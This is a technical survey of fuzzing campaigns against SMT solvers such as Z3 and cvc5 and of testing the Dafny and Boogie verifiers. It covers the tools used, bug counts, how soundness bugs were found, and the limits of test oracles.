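Even a perfect oracle can't reveal a bug if the test formulas never reach the faulty code. Sun and colleagues argue that generating formulas from scratch is an inefficient way to reach code deep in a solver. Many later fuzzers instead alter seed formulas that people wrote or real tools produced. Most of these fuzzers don't try to track the correct answer and rely on differential testing.

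OpFuzz, which Winterer, Zhang and Su describe in their paper on operator mutations, has a very simple design. It replaces one operator in a formula with another that accepts the same types of values and returns the same type. In "x + y > 3", it could replace ">" with "<=" or "=", since all three compare numbers and return true or false. It could not use "*", which returns a number, because the solver would reject the formula before doing any reasoning. OpFuzz makes a few hundred such swaps per seed formula and compares the solvers' answers after each one. It is 212 lines of Python and found hundreds of bugs.

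OpFuzz works well even though its mutants execute little code that the seeds don't. When Winterer, Zhang and Su ran it on 1,000 seeds with 300 mutations each, the seeds alone executed 33.2% of Z3's lines of code, and the mutants raised this to only 33.5%. However, the sequence of steps inside the solver drifted further from the original with each mutation. This is partly because a solver's procedures call each other repeatedly with different inputs, so new behaviour does not require new lines of code. Code coverage, a common measure of how thorough a test is, is therefore a poor guide for solvers.

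OpFuzz soon runs out of mutations to try, because a seed has a fixed number of operators, and each often has only two or three substitutes. Park, Winterer and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Type-Aware Mutation for Testing SMT Solvers*, removed this limit with TypeFuzz, which replaces whole expressions. It picks an expression in the seed, chooses any operator that returns the same type, and uses other expressions from the seed as that operator's arguments.

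In "x + y > 3", TypeFuzz might replace x with "y * 3", since multiplication also returns a number and y and 3 are available as arguments. The result would be "(y * 3) + y > 3". Because the new formula can be larger than the old one, TypeFuzz can keep generating new formulas indefinitely. It must check that it doesn't move a variable outside the "for all" that introduces it, because the variable would have no meaning there.

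To get better seeds, HistFuzz starts from formulas that exposed solver bugs in the past, on the theory that a structure that triggered one bug may trigger another. Researchers have gathered about 3,700 such formulas from public bug reports, according to Sun and colleagues. The fuzzer removes some of a formula's elementary statements, keeps the rest as a skeleton, and fills the gaps with other statements. For example, "x > 0 or y < 5" might become the skeleton "(gap) or (gap)". Sun and colleagues describe a cvc5 bug that, according to the developers, depended on a part of the formula with almost no bearing on its meaning, so a fuzzer that kept only the apparently relevant expression would have missed it.

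Winterer and Su's 2024 tool, ET, enumerates the formulas that a grammar allows, starting with the smallest, and gives each one to the solvers. It needs no seeds and doesn't choose formulas at random. The idea behind it resembles what Donaldson calls the small scope hypothesis, that most defects show up in some small example. Enumeration covers every small formula in a given grammar, which random testing can't guarantee. But the number of formulas grows so quickly with their size that enumeration can't reach bugs that need a large formula.

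Language models can also supply test formulas. Sun and colleagues report that about half of the formulas are invalid when a model is asked for them directly, and that querying a model throughout a long campaign is expensive. Their tool, Once4All, uses the model only at the start. It gives GPT-4 the documentation for a theory and asks for a grammar, then for a Python program that generates random statements from that grammar. The solvers try to read 20 sample statements from each program. If any are invalid, the model receives the error messages and revises the program, for up to ten rounds. The programs then run without the model, and their statements fill the gaps in skeletons taken from old formulas that triggered bugs.

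The main benefit is that Once4All can keep up with new features. People had to write the grammars for earlier fuzzers by hand, and the documentation for many new features is informal. In 24-hour runs, Once4All reached code for a theory specific to cvc5 that none of the six other fuzzers reached. The language model plays no part in judging the answers. Once4All still does that by comparing solvers, or versions of one solver, so it has the blind spots of that method.

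Testers can combine better inputs with better oracles, since the two are largely separate improvements. Yao and colleagues added Falcon's search through solver options to both STORM and OpFuzz, and each tool then found more bugs. *CAST: Continuous Fuzzing for SMT Solvers* (Zhukov, 2026) presents a service that runs differential testing with type-aware mutation as part of the automatic checks on changes to a solver's code. To save time, the service shrinks the collection of seeds by an average of 37% for cvc5 and 81% for Z3 while still covering the changed code. What is new is running the tests at this stage, when developers can fix an error more easily because the change that caused it is recent.

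### From a failing formula to a bug report

The oracle problem comes up again after a fuzzer finds a failure, when developers want the shortest formula that still fails. The original formulas are often large, averaging 4,828 bytes for Once4All. Reduction tools delete pieces of the formula and keep each deletion if the failure persists. This is easy to check for a crash, but when the failure is a wrong unsat, a deletion can change the right answer. For example, removing one side of an "or" can leave a formula with no solution, so the solver's unsat is correct and the reduced formula no longer shows the bug.

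Mansur and colleagues note that ddSMT, the standard reduction tool, does not guarantee that a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. A tester can check each step with a second solver, but that solver must support the same features and give the right answer. STORM uses the failing formula as a new seed instead of deleting parts of it. It then reruns its generator with tighter limits on the number and depth of the assertions, so every candidate has a known solution. In one case this cut a formula from 194 lines to 17.

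Testers must also work out which failures have the same cause. They can group crashes automatically because a crash usually comes with a location in the code, but a wrong answer doesn't. When Winterer, Zhang and Su tested solvers with OpFuzz, they sorted the formulas that produced wrong answers by theory and reported one from each group. After the developers fixed that bug, the researchers reran the other formulas in the group and reported one that still failed. Sun and colleagues used a similar procedure and filed 45 bug reports from 727 failing formulas.

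## What fuzzing found in Z3, CVC4 and cvc5

Until 2019, users of SMT solvers knew of few wrong answers. Winterer counted 146 soundness bugs on Z3's public issue tracker between April 2015 and October 2019, and 42 on CVC4's since July 2010. Researchers then built fuzzers that could detect wrong answers, and one, OpFuzz, found 193 confirmed soundness bugs in Z3 in one year.

The table covers seven campaigns. The figures for YinYang, OpFuzz, TypeFuzz and ET come from Winterer's thesis, and those for STORM from Mansur and colleagues. The HistFuzz figures come from *Validating SMT Solvers via Skeleton Enumeration Empowered by Historical Bug-Triggering Inputs*, by Sun, Yang and colleagues. The figures for Once4All, which the same group built later, come from Sun and colleagues. A confirmed bug is one that the solver's developers accepted as real and distinct.

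| Fuzzer | Period | Solvers | Confirmed | Fixed | Soundness | Invalid model | Crash | In default mode | Soundness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang | Jul–Oct 2019 | Z3, CVC4 | 62 | 57 | 39 | 3 | 17 | all | 63% |
| STORM | published 2020 | seven solvers | 29 (found) | – | 29 | – | – | – | 100% |
| OpFuzz | Sep 2019–Sep 2020 | Z3, CVC4 | 963 | 917 | 226 | 138 | 548 | 575 | 23% |
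| TypeFuzz | Jan–Sep 2021 | Z3, CVC4 | 290 | 278 | 96 | 75 | 119 | 118 | 33% |
| HistFuzz | Dec 2021–Aug 2022 | Z3, cvc5 | 111 | 108 | 15 | 24 | 72 | 55 | 14% |
| ET | published 2024 | Z3, cvc5 | 76 | 32 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 41 | 16% |
| Once4All | published 2025 | Z3, cvc5 | 43 | 40 | 4 | 6 | 35 | – | 9% |

Some rows include bugs of other kinds, such as ET's 27 performance bugs. The breakdown for Once4All adds up to 45 because it covers every report, including two duplicates, and its share is calculated from that total. Excluding STORM, the campaigns found 392 soundness bugs, about a quarter of all the bugs developers confirmed.

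### From failing formulas to confirmed bugs

One defect can make a solver fail on many formulas. HistFuzz produced more than 4,000 formulas that seemed to expose a bug. Its developers grouped these into 149 reports, of which the solver teams confirmed 111, marked 11 as duplicates and declined to fix 14. OpFuzz led to 1,254 reports, including 116 duplicates and 153 that the solver teams rejected.

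Winterer's thesis reports the best-known total in the field, 1,825 unique bugs found in Z3, CVC4 and cvc5 over five years. That number is the sum of all reports from the thesis's five campaigns (76 for YinYang, 1,254 for OpFuzz, 322 for TypeFuzz, 31 for Janus and 102 for ET) and 40 from a side experiment, so it includes reports that developers marked as duplicates or rejected. The same six sources add up to 1,446 confirmed bugs and 1,333 fixed ones, and the second figure matches the thesis's count of fixed bugs.

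The headline figure of 483 soundness bugs also counts reports rather than confirmed bugs. The thesis lists 373 confirmed soundness bugs for YinYang, OpFuzz, TypeFuzz and ET. Janus adds none because it looked for incompleteness, and the side experiment adds at most 29, its total number of confirmed bugs. The confirmed total is therefore between 373 and 402. Soundness bugs make up 26% of reports and between 26% and 28% of confirmed bugs, so their share hardly changes.

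Even the number of confirmed bugs depends on how developers judge duplicates. According to Winterer, Z3's main developer closed a TypeFuzz report as a duplicate whenever an open report contained a similar-looking formula. Similar-looking formulas can trigger different bugs, so the count may have missed some. However, the campaigns tested the latest development versions, so a later fuzzer was unlikely to recount a bug that had already been fixed.

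### Why the share of soundness bugs varies

The soundness share ranges from 9% for Once4All to 63% for YinYang and 100% for STORM. Much of this spread comes from what each fuzzer could detect and what its users chose to report. STORM's share is 100% because Mansur and colleagues looked for wrong unsats and counted only those. YinYang also generates only formulas whose correct answer is known. Its developers stopped reporting performance bugs after the first few and concentrated on wrong answers and crashes, which raised the share further.

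The other five fuzzers rely on comparing solvers, which exposes crashes more easily than wrong answers. Winterer notes that CVC4 often returned "unknown" or timed out on OpFuzz's formulas with nonlinear arithmetic, where variables are multiplied or divided by each other. When it did, any wrong answer from Z3 went unnoticed.

YinYang also found an unsatisfiable formula for which Z3 and CVC4 both returned sat. Comparing the two solvers' results would have missed these bugs because the results agreed. Each solver's developers fixed its bug.

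How the solvers are built for testing also affects the share. For the YinYang campaign, Winterer compiled the solvers with internal checks switched on, so that a solver stops when it reaches a state its developers thought impossible. For HistFuzz, Sun and colleagues added a tool that stops the solver when it misuses memory. Some of the resulting crashes would not occur in an ordinary build, where the solver would keep running and might return a right answer, a wrong one or none. Crash counts therefore depend partly on which checks the testers used.

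The reporting procedure also favours crashes, because testers can report many at once but usually report wrong answers one at a time for each theory. ET has a low share of soundness bugs because more than a third of its confirmed bugs concern performance. Without those, soundness bugs make up 24% of its total, almost the same as for OpFuzz.

These shares don't measure how often users get wrong answers. Measuring that would require a count of all the queries users send, and fuzzers send very unusual ones. YinYang generated about 800 million formulas in four months and found about one distinct soundness bug per 20 million. This ratio isn't an error rate either, because each bug can affect many formulas, and the testers chose theories and constructions that were likely to trigger bugs.

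### Few sources separate wrong unsat from wrong sat

Most published totals don't separate wrong sat answers from wrong unsat answers, and the best available breakdown covers only 20 bugs. Winterer took the soundness bugs found by the fuzzer YinYang and kept those it could find again within 30 minutes from the original seeds. In 16 of the 20 cases, the solver answered sat for a formula that had no solution. The other four, two in Z3 and two in CVC4, were wrong unsat answers.

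YinYang had 46,760 satisfiable seeds and 28,337 unsatisfiable ones, so a shortage of satisfiable seeds does not explain this imbalance. But the sample is too small to support a general ratio. Even if it were random, four out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and it was not random, because it contains only the bugs that were easy to find again. The 20% is therefore not a reliable estimate for all 483 reports.

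The fuzzer STORM found 29 bugs, the largest set in which every error is known to be a wrong unsat. Mansur and colleagues used it to test seven solvers on 43 logics, which are SMT-LIB's standard combinations of theories and permitted features. They found wrong unsats in three solvers and 15 logics. Winterer's comparison of fuzzers lists 21 soundness bugs found by STORM in Z3 and none in CVC4.

Labels for individual bugs are not always reliable either. Winterer's thesis first describes one CVC4 string bug as a sat answer where unsat was correct, but later classifies it as a wrong unsat. The first description is right, because the formula has no solution.

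### Where the bugs were

Strings and nonlinear arithmetic account for most of the early findings. All of YinYang's 62 confirmed bugs were in these two areas, though it tested little else. OpFuzz covered many more theories, and its results still lean the same way:

| Area | Soundness bugs in Z3 | Soundness bugs in CVC4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | 63 | 7 |
| Nonlinear arithmetic | 65 | 8 |
| Linear arithmetic | 21 | 6 |
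| Everything else | 44 | 12 |
| Total | 193 | 33 |

These numbers do not show which theories have the most bugs per line of code or per query, because OpFuzz treated all its seed files equally and so tested theories with more seeds more heavily. Later campaigns found different patterns. In HistFuzz's results for Z3, the most common logic accounted for only 8 of 59 confirmed bugs. ET used one hand-written grammar for each standard theory, and its reports of wrong answers, invalid models and crashes came mostly from real arithmetic, arrays and floating-point numbers. The bugs it found in string solving were mainly performance bugs. Developers may have fixed the string solvers by then, or ET's very small formulas may have suited other theories better.

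The fixes give some idea of what caused the bugs. Winterer matched 377 changes to Z3 and 101 changes to CVC4 with individual OpFuzz reports. The procedures for nonlinear arithmetic stood out in both solvers, as did the rewriters, which replace an expression with a simpler one that should mean the same. Of the Z3 fixes, 163 changed no more than about ten lines, and most of these dealt with an overlooked special case. A few fixes were much larger, and one for a soundness bug in Z3's string reasoning changed 572 lines.

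Many of the confirmed bugs appear only with non-default options. Bugs in default mode make up 60% of OpFuzz's confirmed total, 41% of TypeFuzz's and 50% of HistFuzz's. Among soundness bugs alone, 142 of OpFuzz's 226 were in default mode, as were 8 of HistFuzz's 15. TypeFuzz has the lowest share partly because Z3's main developer asked the researchers to test a new core, a replacement for the central part of the solver, before it became the default. That core accounted for 74 of TypeFuzz's confirmed bugs and 26 of HistFuzz's. Reporting these bugs helped the developers, but few users would have encountered them at the time.

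The HistFuzz abstract gives 23 soundness and invalid-model bugs in default mode, but the detailed figures, 8 and 14, add up to 22.

### How long bugs stayed hidden

Researchers estimate a bug's age by running the failing formula on older releases to find the earliest one that also fails. YinYang found eight soundness bugs that were already in Z3 4.5.0, released in November 2016, and two already in CVC4 1.5, released in July 2017. These bugs had survived two to three years of ordinary use, regression tests and earlier fuzzing.

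In 2021 TypeFuzz found 20 soundness bugs in CVC4's default mode. Seven were at least two years old, so they predated the earlier fuzzing campaigns, which had all missed them. One bug was four years old. A developer had put two arguments in the wrong order in the check that decides when a simplification rule applies.

The soundness bugs TypeFuzz found in Z3 were newer. The oldest first appeared in version 4.8.8, released in April 2020, so it was at most about a year and a half old when found. This may be because YinYang, STORM and OpFuzz, which had found far more bugs in Z3 than in CVC4, had already exposed many of Z3's older ones. Z3's developers may also have rewritten much of the relevant code by then.

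Many of the bugs that fuzzers find are recent. Sun and colleagues found that only 46 of HistFuzz's 111 confirmed bugs affected Z3 4.8.14 or cvc5 0.0.5, the releases from around the start of the campaign. Of TypeFuzz's 86 confirmed bugs in CVC4, 15 affected version 1.8, the last release that Winterer checked. Most of Once4All's bugs were present only in development versions, although three in Z3 had lasted for more than six years.

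A bug that developers introduce and fix between two releases never reaches people who install only official releases, but it counts as much in a fuzzing campaign's total as one that has affected users for years. Estimates of a bug's age are probably too low, because researchers stop at the oldest release they chose to test. An older version may also contain the same defect but process the failing formula differently and give the right answer by luck.

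### How developers handled the reports

Developers have fixed nearly all the bugs they confirmed in most of these campaigns, including 95% of OpFuzz's and 97% of HistFuzz's. The exception is ET, with fixes for 32 of its 76 confirmed bugs. HistFuzz led to 17 soundness reports against Z3, of which the developers confirmed nine, marked four as duplicates and declined to fix two. They had fixed eight of the nine when the paper appeared. The cvc5 developers confirmed and fixed all six of the soundness bugs reported to them.

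A fix can take more than one attempt. Mansur and colleagues describe a wrong unsat result in Z3's linear integer arithmetic that two developers discussed over eight comments. They closed the report, reopened it a day later because something still needed fixing, and closed it for good three days later. The repair changed Z3's implementation of Gomory cuts, a standard way to rule out solutions that are not whole numbers.

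Solver teams have also tried to guide the testing. The cvc5 developers publish a list of the options they want fuzzers to cover, and one of the developers encouraged the HistFuzz researchers to look for more significant bugs. A developer also suggested combining reports that might be related into a single issue. These practices reduce developers' work but make the number of reports a worse measure of the number of defects.

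### What the falling yields mean

Later campaigns found far fewer bugs per month. OpFuzz averaged about 80 confirmed bugs a month, TypeFuzz 39 and HistFuzz 12. The monthly average for soundness bugs fell from 19 to 13 and then to fewer than two. Computing power does not explain the decline, since the campaigns used roughly 32, 38 and 40 processor cores. They may have differed more in how much human effort went into sorting and reporting failures.

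The obvious explanation is that the solvers improved. Developers fixed hundreds of bugs, and Winterer found direct evidence of progress by running ET on 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and cvc5 from about six years, using the same eight million small formulas for each. Recent releases failed on fewer formulas in both the Z3 and CVC4/cvc5 lines. However, the test compared each Z3 release with the latest cvc5, and each CVC4 or cvc5 release with the latest Z3, so it could not detect errors that a release shared with its reference. Developers had also spent years fixing bugs that fuzzers found, so we would expect the solvers to improve on fuzzer-generated formulas.

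Some of the decline comes from the limits of the fuzzers. A fuzzer that makes only certain changes to its seed formulas eventually exposes most of the bugs those changes can trigger, and then finds few more even if many others remain. TypeFuzz, which can make changes that OpFuzz cannot, found 30 soundness bugs in CVC4 in under eight months, almost as many as OpFuzz had found there in a year.

After several years of fuzzing by different groups, ET found that cvc5, in its default mode, wrongly returned unsat for a formula of two short equations. Random fuzzers had missed this formula, which ET reached by working through the possibilities in order. The bug had passed from CVC4 into cvc5 and gone unnoticed for two and a half years. The developers fixed it promptly and labelled the fix "major".

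The HistFuzz evaluation also suggests that each fuzzer finds only some of the bugs. Five fuzzers ran for 120 hours each on Z3 4.8.5 and CVC4 1.7, two old releases with many known bugs. HistFuzz found the most bugs, 11, and no other fuzzer found more than two of those. This small overlap can't be used to estimate how many bugs remain, because that would require the fuzzers to find bugs at random. It does show that a solver's soundness is only weakly supported when one fuzzer finds no bugs in it.

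Sun and colleagues ran a similar test for Once4All on much newer releases, Z3 4.14.0 and cvc5 1.2.1. None of the six older fuzzers found more than three known bugs in 24 hours. The researchers conclude that older methods struggle to find bugs in recent versions. Once4All found more bugs in the same releases, so the older fuzzers were missing some, and better solvers alone can't explain their low counts.

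New code also keeps introducing bugs. Of the bugs that Once4All found, 11 involved new theories or solver-specific features that the earlier fuzzers could not test. A developer replied that his most recent patch had caused one of the bugs. ET found four times as many confirmed bugs in cvc5 as in Z3, reversing the earlier pattern, and Winterer partly attributes this to the extensive changes between CVC4 and cvc5. A solver's newer parts can therefore still be unreliable even as its older parts become more reliable.

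So far, these campaigns have used AI mainly to reach such features. Once4All found four soundness bugs using formula generators that GPT-4 wrote. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 made little difference to the number of known bugs found in a 24-hour test, which may reflect the fuzzer's design more than the models' abilities. All three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the four bugs are a poor guide to what AI can find now.

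## What testing found in Dafny and Boogie

Even when the solver is correct, an error in the translation, the background axioms or the compiler can undermine a "verified" verdict. Researchers have tested these layers far less than they have tested solvers. Studies of Dafny, Boogie and VerCors mostly report compiler errors and correct programs that the verifier rejected.

The oracle problem is harder for verifiers than for solvers. Checking a solver's answer requires knowing whether a formula has a solution, but checking a verifier's answer requires knowing whether a whole program meets its specification on every input, which no algorithm can decide in general. A verifier fuzzer also has to supply the specification, because a random program without one gives the verifier little to prove. Comparing two tools doesn't help with Dafny, which has only one verifier. When a test exposes an error,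 someone has to work out which layer caused it, since a false axiom and a wrong unsat result can produce the same false verdict.

### Programs with a known verdict

*Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase et al., 2022) describes XDsmith, the first fuzzer to cover both Dafny's verifier and its compilers. XDsmith avoids the oracle problem by generating programs that always finish and have exactly one execution. To ensure this, it gives the main method no input and leaves out loops, recursion and operations that change objects in memory. It then runs each program, records the values that enter and leave each method, and writes specifications that describe that run.

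Suppose the program calls the absolute-value method with x = -7 and gets 7 back. XDsmith adds the precondition that x equals -7 and the postcondition that y equals 7. It also adds assertions chosen to be true or false on this run, such as y + 1 > 0 (true) or y < 5 (false). Dafny should accept the program if everything XDsmith added is true and reject it otherwise. If Dafny accepts a program with a false assertion, that is a soundness bug. Irfan and colleagues call it a precision bug when Dafny rejects a correct program that it could reasonably have proved.

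The programs use integers, Booleans, strings, arrays and collections such as sets and maps. To test the compilers, XDsmith translates a program into C#, Java, Go and JavaScript, runs all four versions and compares what they print. The campaign lasted three months and generated about 100,000 programs a day, with half the computing threads testing the verifier and half the compilers. It led to 31 bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed:

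| How the bug came to light | Verifier, soundness | Verifier, precision | Compiler | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the verifier | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Testing the compilers | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| By hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 31 |

The tests for soundness bugs in the verifier found none. The compiler tests found two, and the researchers noticed a third while writing down Dafny's rules for XDsmith. They describe two of the three. In both, Dafny failed to report that a program broke a rule of the language, but neither involved a proof of a false assertion. In one, the compilers then produced malformed code, so the faulty program would not have run. By the time the paper appeared, the developers had fixed eight of the 31 bugs, none of them in the verifier.

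XDsmith relies on one of the compilers to find out what a program does, so a compiler bug can look like a verifier bug. In one case, since fixed, every compiler translated the "superset" operator as "subset". Comparing the compilers didn't reveal the bug because they all produced the same wrong result. The researchers found it because XDsmith recorded that result as true and the verifier correctly rejected it.

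This design leaves much of the verifier untested. Each precondition fixes a method's inputs to single values, so the verifier reasons about only one case, whereas real specifications cover many inputs at once. Whenever XDsmith found a bug, the researchers stopped it from generating the features responsible so that it wouldn't keep finding the same bug, but this also left the code around that bug less tested. In a separate trial, 100 XDsmith programs together executed at most about 30% of the verifier's lines, while a single example program from Dafny's documentation executed 27%.

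### What a soundness bug means for a compiler

Two later fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, cover more of the language, including loops and, in fuzz-d, classes. Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, in *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (2024), used them to test only the compiler. They switched the verifier off to test more programs, so these tests could not have exposed a verifier error.

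Like XDsmith, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz compare the outputs from several target languages. They can also predict the correct output, which can expose an error that all the target languages share. Fuzz-d does this with its own Dafny interpreter, and DafnyFuzz does it by executing each statement while generating the program. DafnyFuzz can also write one program in several equivalent forms, for example by swapping the two sides of an addition, and check that the results match.

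The two tools found 24 bugs that XDsmith could not have found. Developers had confirmed 18 and fixed nine by the time of publication. Donaldson and colleagues classify nine of the 24 as soundness issues, in which the compiled code runs but behaves differently from the source program, either computing a wrong result or stopping with an error. Most of the others made the compiler crash or produce code that the target language's compiler rejected, so a developer notices them before the program is in use.

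In one soundness issue, since fixed, the compiled Java code compared arrays by their contents. Dafny compares them by identity, so two arrays created separately are different even if they hold the same numbers. A programmer could correctly prove in Dafny that two such arrays are different, but the Java program would treat them as equal. Because the proof is valid and the source code is right, such a bug evades both code review and formal verification, as Donaldson points out. Testing the compiled program can still reveal it.

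The count of nine is partly a matter of judgement. According to the paper, Dafny's developers labelled five of the issues as soundness problems and the researchers classified the other four themselves, but the paper's list of individual issues shows six and three. The list also marks one of the nine as a duplicate, and shows each as a soundness problem in only one or two of the target languages. One issue affected all five languages, but the C#, Java and Go versions failed to compile, and only the Python and JavaScript versions ran before stopping with an error.

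Some apparent bugs turned out to be misunderstandings of how Dafny is supposed to behave. The fuzzers' predictions depend on that intended behavior, which Dafny's documentation left unclear in several places. The developers rewrote parts of the documentation as a result.

Fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz still miss much of the code. In eight-hour runs, fuzz-d executed 46% of the measured lines, DafnyFuzz 39% and XDsmith 33%. Dafny's regression tests executed 74%, but the fuzzers reached some code that those tests missed.

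### Testing each change to Dafny

*Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (2025) describes CompFuzzCI, which runs fuzz-d on each proposed change to Dafny. Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson built it with help from Dafny's developers at Amazon. CompFuzzCI starts after the regression tests pass, so that it doesn't report problems the developers already know about. If it finds a failure, it can search the project's history for the change that introduced it.

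During about four months of deployment, CompFuzzCI found three new bugs, all confirmed. One was a miscompilation in the Java output, one made the compiler crash, and one made the parser reject valid programs. The first two came from identifiable changes to the code, and the change that caused the crash was a fix for another bug. The parser bug had been there since at least November 2021.

Boonriong and colleagues also measured how many known bugs this method would have caught. They started with 2,727 reports on Dafny's issue tracker and selected 20 past compiler bugs whose origin they could identify. They left out miscompilations because it is hard to tell whether two of them have the same cause. They then ran CompFuzzCI ten times on each of the 13 changes that had introduced the bugs, using ten copies of the fuzzer for two hours per run.

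CompFuzzCI found four of the 20 bugs in every run and two more in at least half the runs. It never found the other 14. Some needed a complicated combination of features, and fuzz-d couldn't trigger others because, for example, it doesn't generate recursive programs and always writes declarations in the same order. A longer run would have helped with at least one of the missed bugs, which fuzz-d had previously found in a 12-hour campaign.

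This is the most direct evidence of how many bugs a Dafny fuzzer misses. The sample is small and contains only compiler crashes and cases of invalid code, so the 70% miss rate may not apply to soundness bugs. But it shows that a fuzzer can find nothing wrong with a change that contains a bug.

CompFuzzCI was less useful on unfinished code. Dafny's developers were still adding Rust support, and the fuzzer kept reporting features they had not yet implemented.

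### Checking Boogie against a simple definition of the language

Unlike these fuzzers, BCC (short for "Boogie consistency checker") tests Boogie on its own. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (Losavio, Paganoni and Furia, 2025) starts from a very small part of the Boogie language, in which a program has one procedure and uses only integers, Booleans, assignments, "if" statements, loops and assertions. A short set of formal rules defines what each statement does, and BCC can execute a program by applying the rules one at a time.

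Every variable starts with a fixed value and nothing is random, so each program again has only one execution. Boogie should reject the program if an assertion fails and accept it if it finishes without a failure. Boogie should also accept a program that enters an endless loop before any assertion fails, because it does not check whether programs finish. BCC detects such a loop when the program returns to a state it has already been in. It stops after 100,000 steps if none of these outcomes has occurred.

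Losavio and colleagues generated three million programs. About two million contained an undeclared variable or a type error, and Boogie caught every one. The other million reached the verification stage:

| What the program does when BCC runs it | Boogie accepts | Boogie rejects | Boogie times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes with no failed assertion | 6,981 | 349 | 0 |
| Loops forever with no failed assertion | 258,808 | 64,998 | 15 |
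| Fails an assertion | 0 | 667,397 | 11 |
| Is still running after 100,000 steps | 1,223 | 480 | 0 |

Boogie accepted none of the 667,408 programs that fail an assertion. If these programs were a random sample, the true acceptance rate would very probably be below 1 in 200,000. That is a strong result for programs of this kind, but the programs contain no axioms, preconditions, arrays or "for all" statements, which make up much of what Dafny sends to Boogie. BCC also checks only the overall verdict, so if Boogie missed one failing assertion but rejected the program because of another, BCC would not detect the miss. The larger programs have about a hundred statements each, so they may contain several failing assertions.

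These tests used Z3 4.8.8, a 2020 release in which the solver fuzzer TypeFuzz had found a soundness bug. BCC's programs evidently did not trigger the bug, and Losavio and colleagues consider such simple random programs unlikely to trigger it.

Boogie wrongly rejected 65,347 programs, about 20% of the correct ones. Much of this is unsurprising, because BCC's programs have no loop invariants, and generating a useful invariant for a random loop is hard. Switching on Boogie's option for inferring invariants reduced the number of wrong rejections to 14,856.

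A missing invariant does not explain all the rejections. Losavio and colleagues examined 40 of the wrongly rejected programs by hand and found 23 that needed no invariant, because the failing assertion was in code that could never run. Boogie still accepted 14 of the 23 once the option was on. The option also changes how Boogie builds its formulas, and that alone can decide whether a proof succeeds.

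### Equivalent programs, different verdicts

In *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018), Chen and Furia had already studied this brittleness, in which a proof depends on details that should not matter. They give a correct Boogie program with five declarations whose order does not affect the program's meaning. Boogie verified the program in exactly half of the 120 possible orders.

The tool µgie made over 87,000 variants of 135 Boogie programs, which ranged from six lines to more than 8,500. The variants had small changes that preserve a program's meaning, such as swapping two declarations, merging two preconditions into one, exchanging the branches of an "if" after negating the test, or adding an assertion that "true" is true. A proof was brittle if Boogie verified the original program but not the variant.

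The newest version of Boogie that Chen and Furia tested could verify 113 of the original programs. In the main experiment, which mixed different kinds of change, 13 of the 113 had at least one variant that Boogie failed to verify. Applying each kind of change separately raised the number to 16.

Programs generated by other verifiers were the most brittle. In the main experiment, 6 of 24 programs from Dafny were brittle, as were 5 of 13 from AutoProof, a verifier for the language Eiffel. None of the 51 programs with a simple, repetitive structure was brittle, though some had thousands of lines. Programs from Dafny and AutoProof come with long lists of axioms describing memory and data types, so Chen and Furia's result is more relevant to everyday use of Dafny than BCC's tiny programs are.

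Of the 350 failing variants in the main experiment, 252 exceeded the 20-second time limit. Boogie reported a failed proof for 88 and a type error for 10. The type errors occurred before Boogie called Z3, so Z3 could not have caused them. The five-declaration example also suggests that Boogie contributed to the failures, because Why3, another intermediate verifier, proved all 120 versions using Z3. Chen and Furia conclude that Boogie is at least partly responsible for the brittleness.

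This method can hardly reveal a soundness bug, because every variant of a correct program is also correct, and Boogie's only possible mistake is to reject it. Chen and Furia also tried some programs that Boogie had rejected, and report that random changes are unlikely to make one pass. Even if one did pass, that would not prove Boogie wrong, because the original program might have been correct.

### Crashes in other verifiers

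In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) used their tool, AValAnCHE, to look for crashes in VerCors, a Viper-based verifier for Java and other languages. They explicitly excluded unsoundness and incompleteness, and they skipped the proof stage for their main measurements. They wanted to make VerCors more dependable for people outside the team that built it.

AValAnCHE found several crashes in VerCors, mostly shallow ones with an obvious cause. VerCors rejected purely random text at once, so the successful tests used a grammar. Nauta and colleagues also tried the approach on other verifiers. They found three problems in VeriFast, two of them new, and one known bug in Viper's own verifiers. They found none in Dafny, perhaps because earlier fuzzers had already tested it. This is mild evidence that Dafny's front end is robust, but it isn't evidence about whether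 Dafny's proofs are right.

### Soundness bugs that the verifier fuzzers did not find

Irfan and colleagues note that Fonseca and colleagues found several other soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier in 2017 while testing other researchers' verified distributed systems for faults.

Dafny's developers also report soundness bugs. The release notes for version 4.6.0, reproduced in Softpedia's *Dafny Changelog* (2024), label one fix a "soundness issue". The verifier had omitted a check on the arguments of predicates that relate two states of a program's memory. XDsmith was unlikely to find this bug because it does not generate programs that change memory.

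Dafny's issue tracker does not give a reliable total of soundness bugs, because the developers use a single "bug" label for crashes, unsoundness and incorrect output. Ecosyste.ms, a site that collects statistics on open-source projects, counts 653 issues with that label. It also counts 99 issues labelled for the verifier, 85 for the resolver (which works out what names and types refer to) and 72 for code generation. Some of these may be feature requests, and the labels do not show how many of the verifier issues involved a false verdict.

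### Sound verifiers or small grammars

Only two of the projects could have caught the verifier accepting a program with a false assertion:

| Tool | Tested | Could detect a false assertion that passes | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| µgie, 2018 | Boogie | No | 16 brittle programs |
| XDsmith, 2022 | Dafny's verifier and compilers | Yes, found none | 3 soundness and 8 precision bugs in the verifier, 19 compiler bugs |
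| fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, 2024 | Dafny's compiler | No | 24 bugs, 9 of them soundness issues |
| CompFuzzCI, 2025 | Dafny's compiler | No | 3 bugs |
| BCC, 2025 | Boogie | Yes, found none | 65,347 correct programs rejected |
| AValAnCHE, 2026 | VerCors and others | No | Crashes |

XDsmith and BCC together ran millions of programs without finding such a case, which is evidence that the commonly used parts of Dafny and Boogie are sound. Simple mistakes in how Boogie handles assignments, branches or assertions would probably have shown up.

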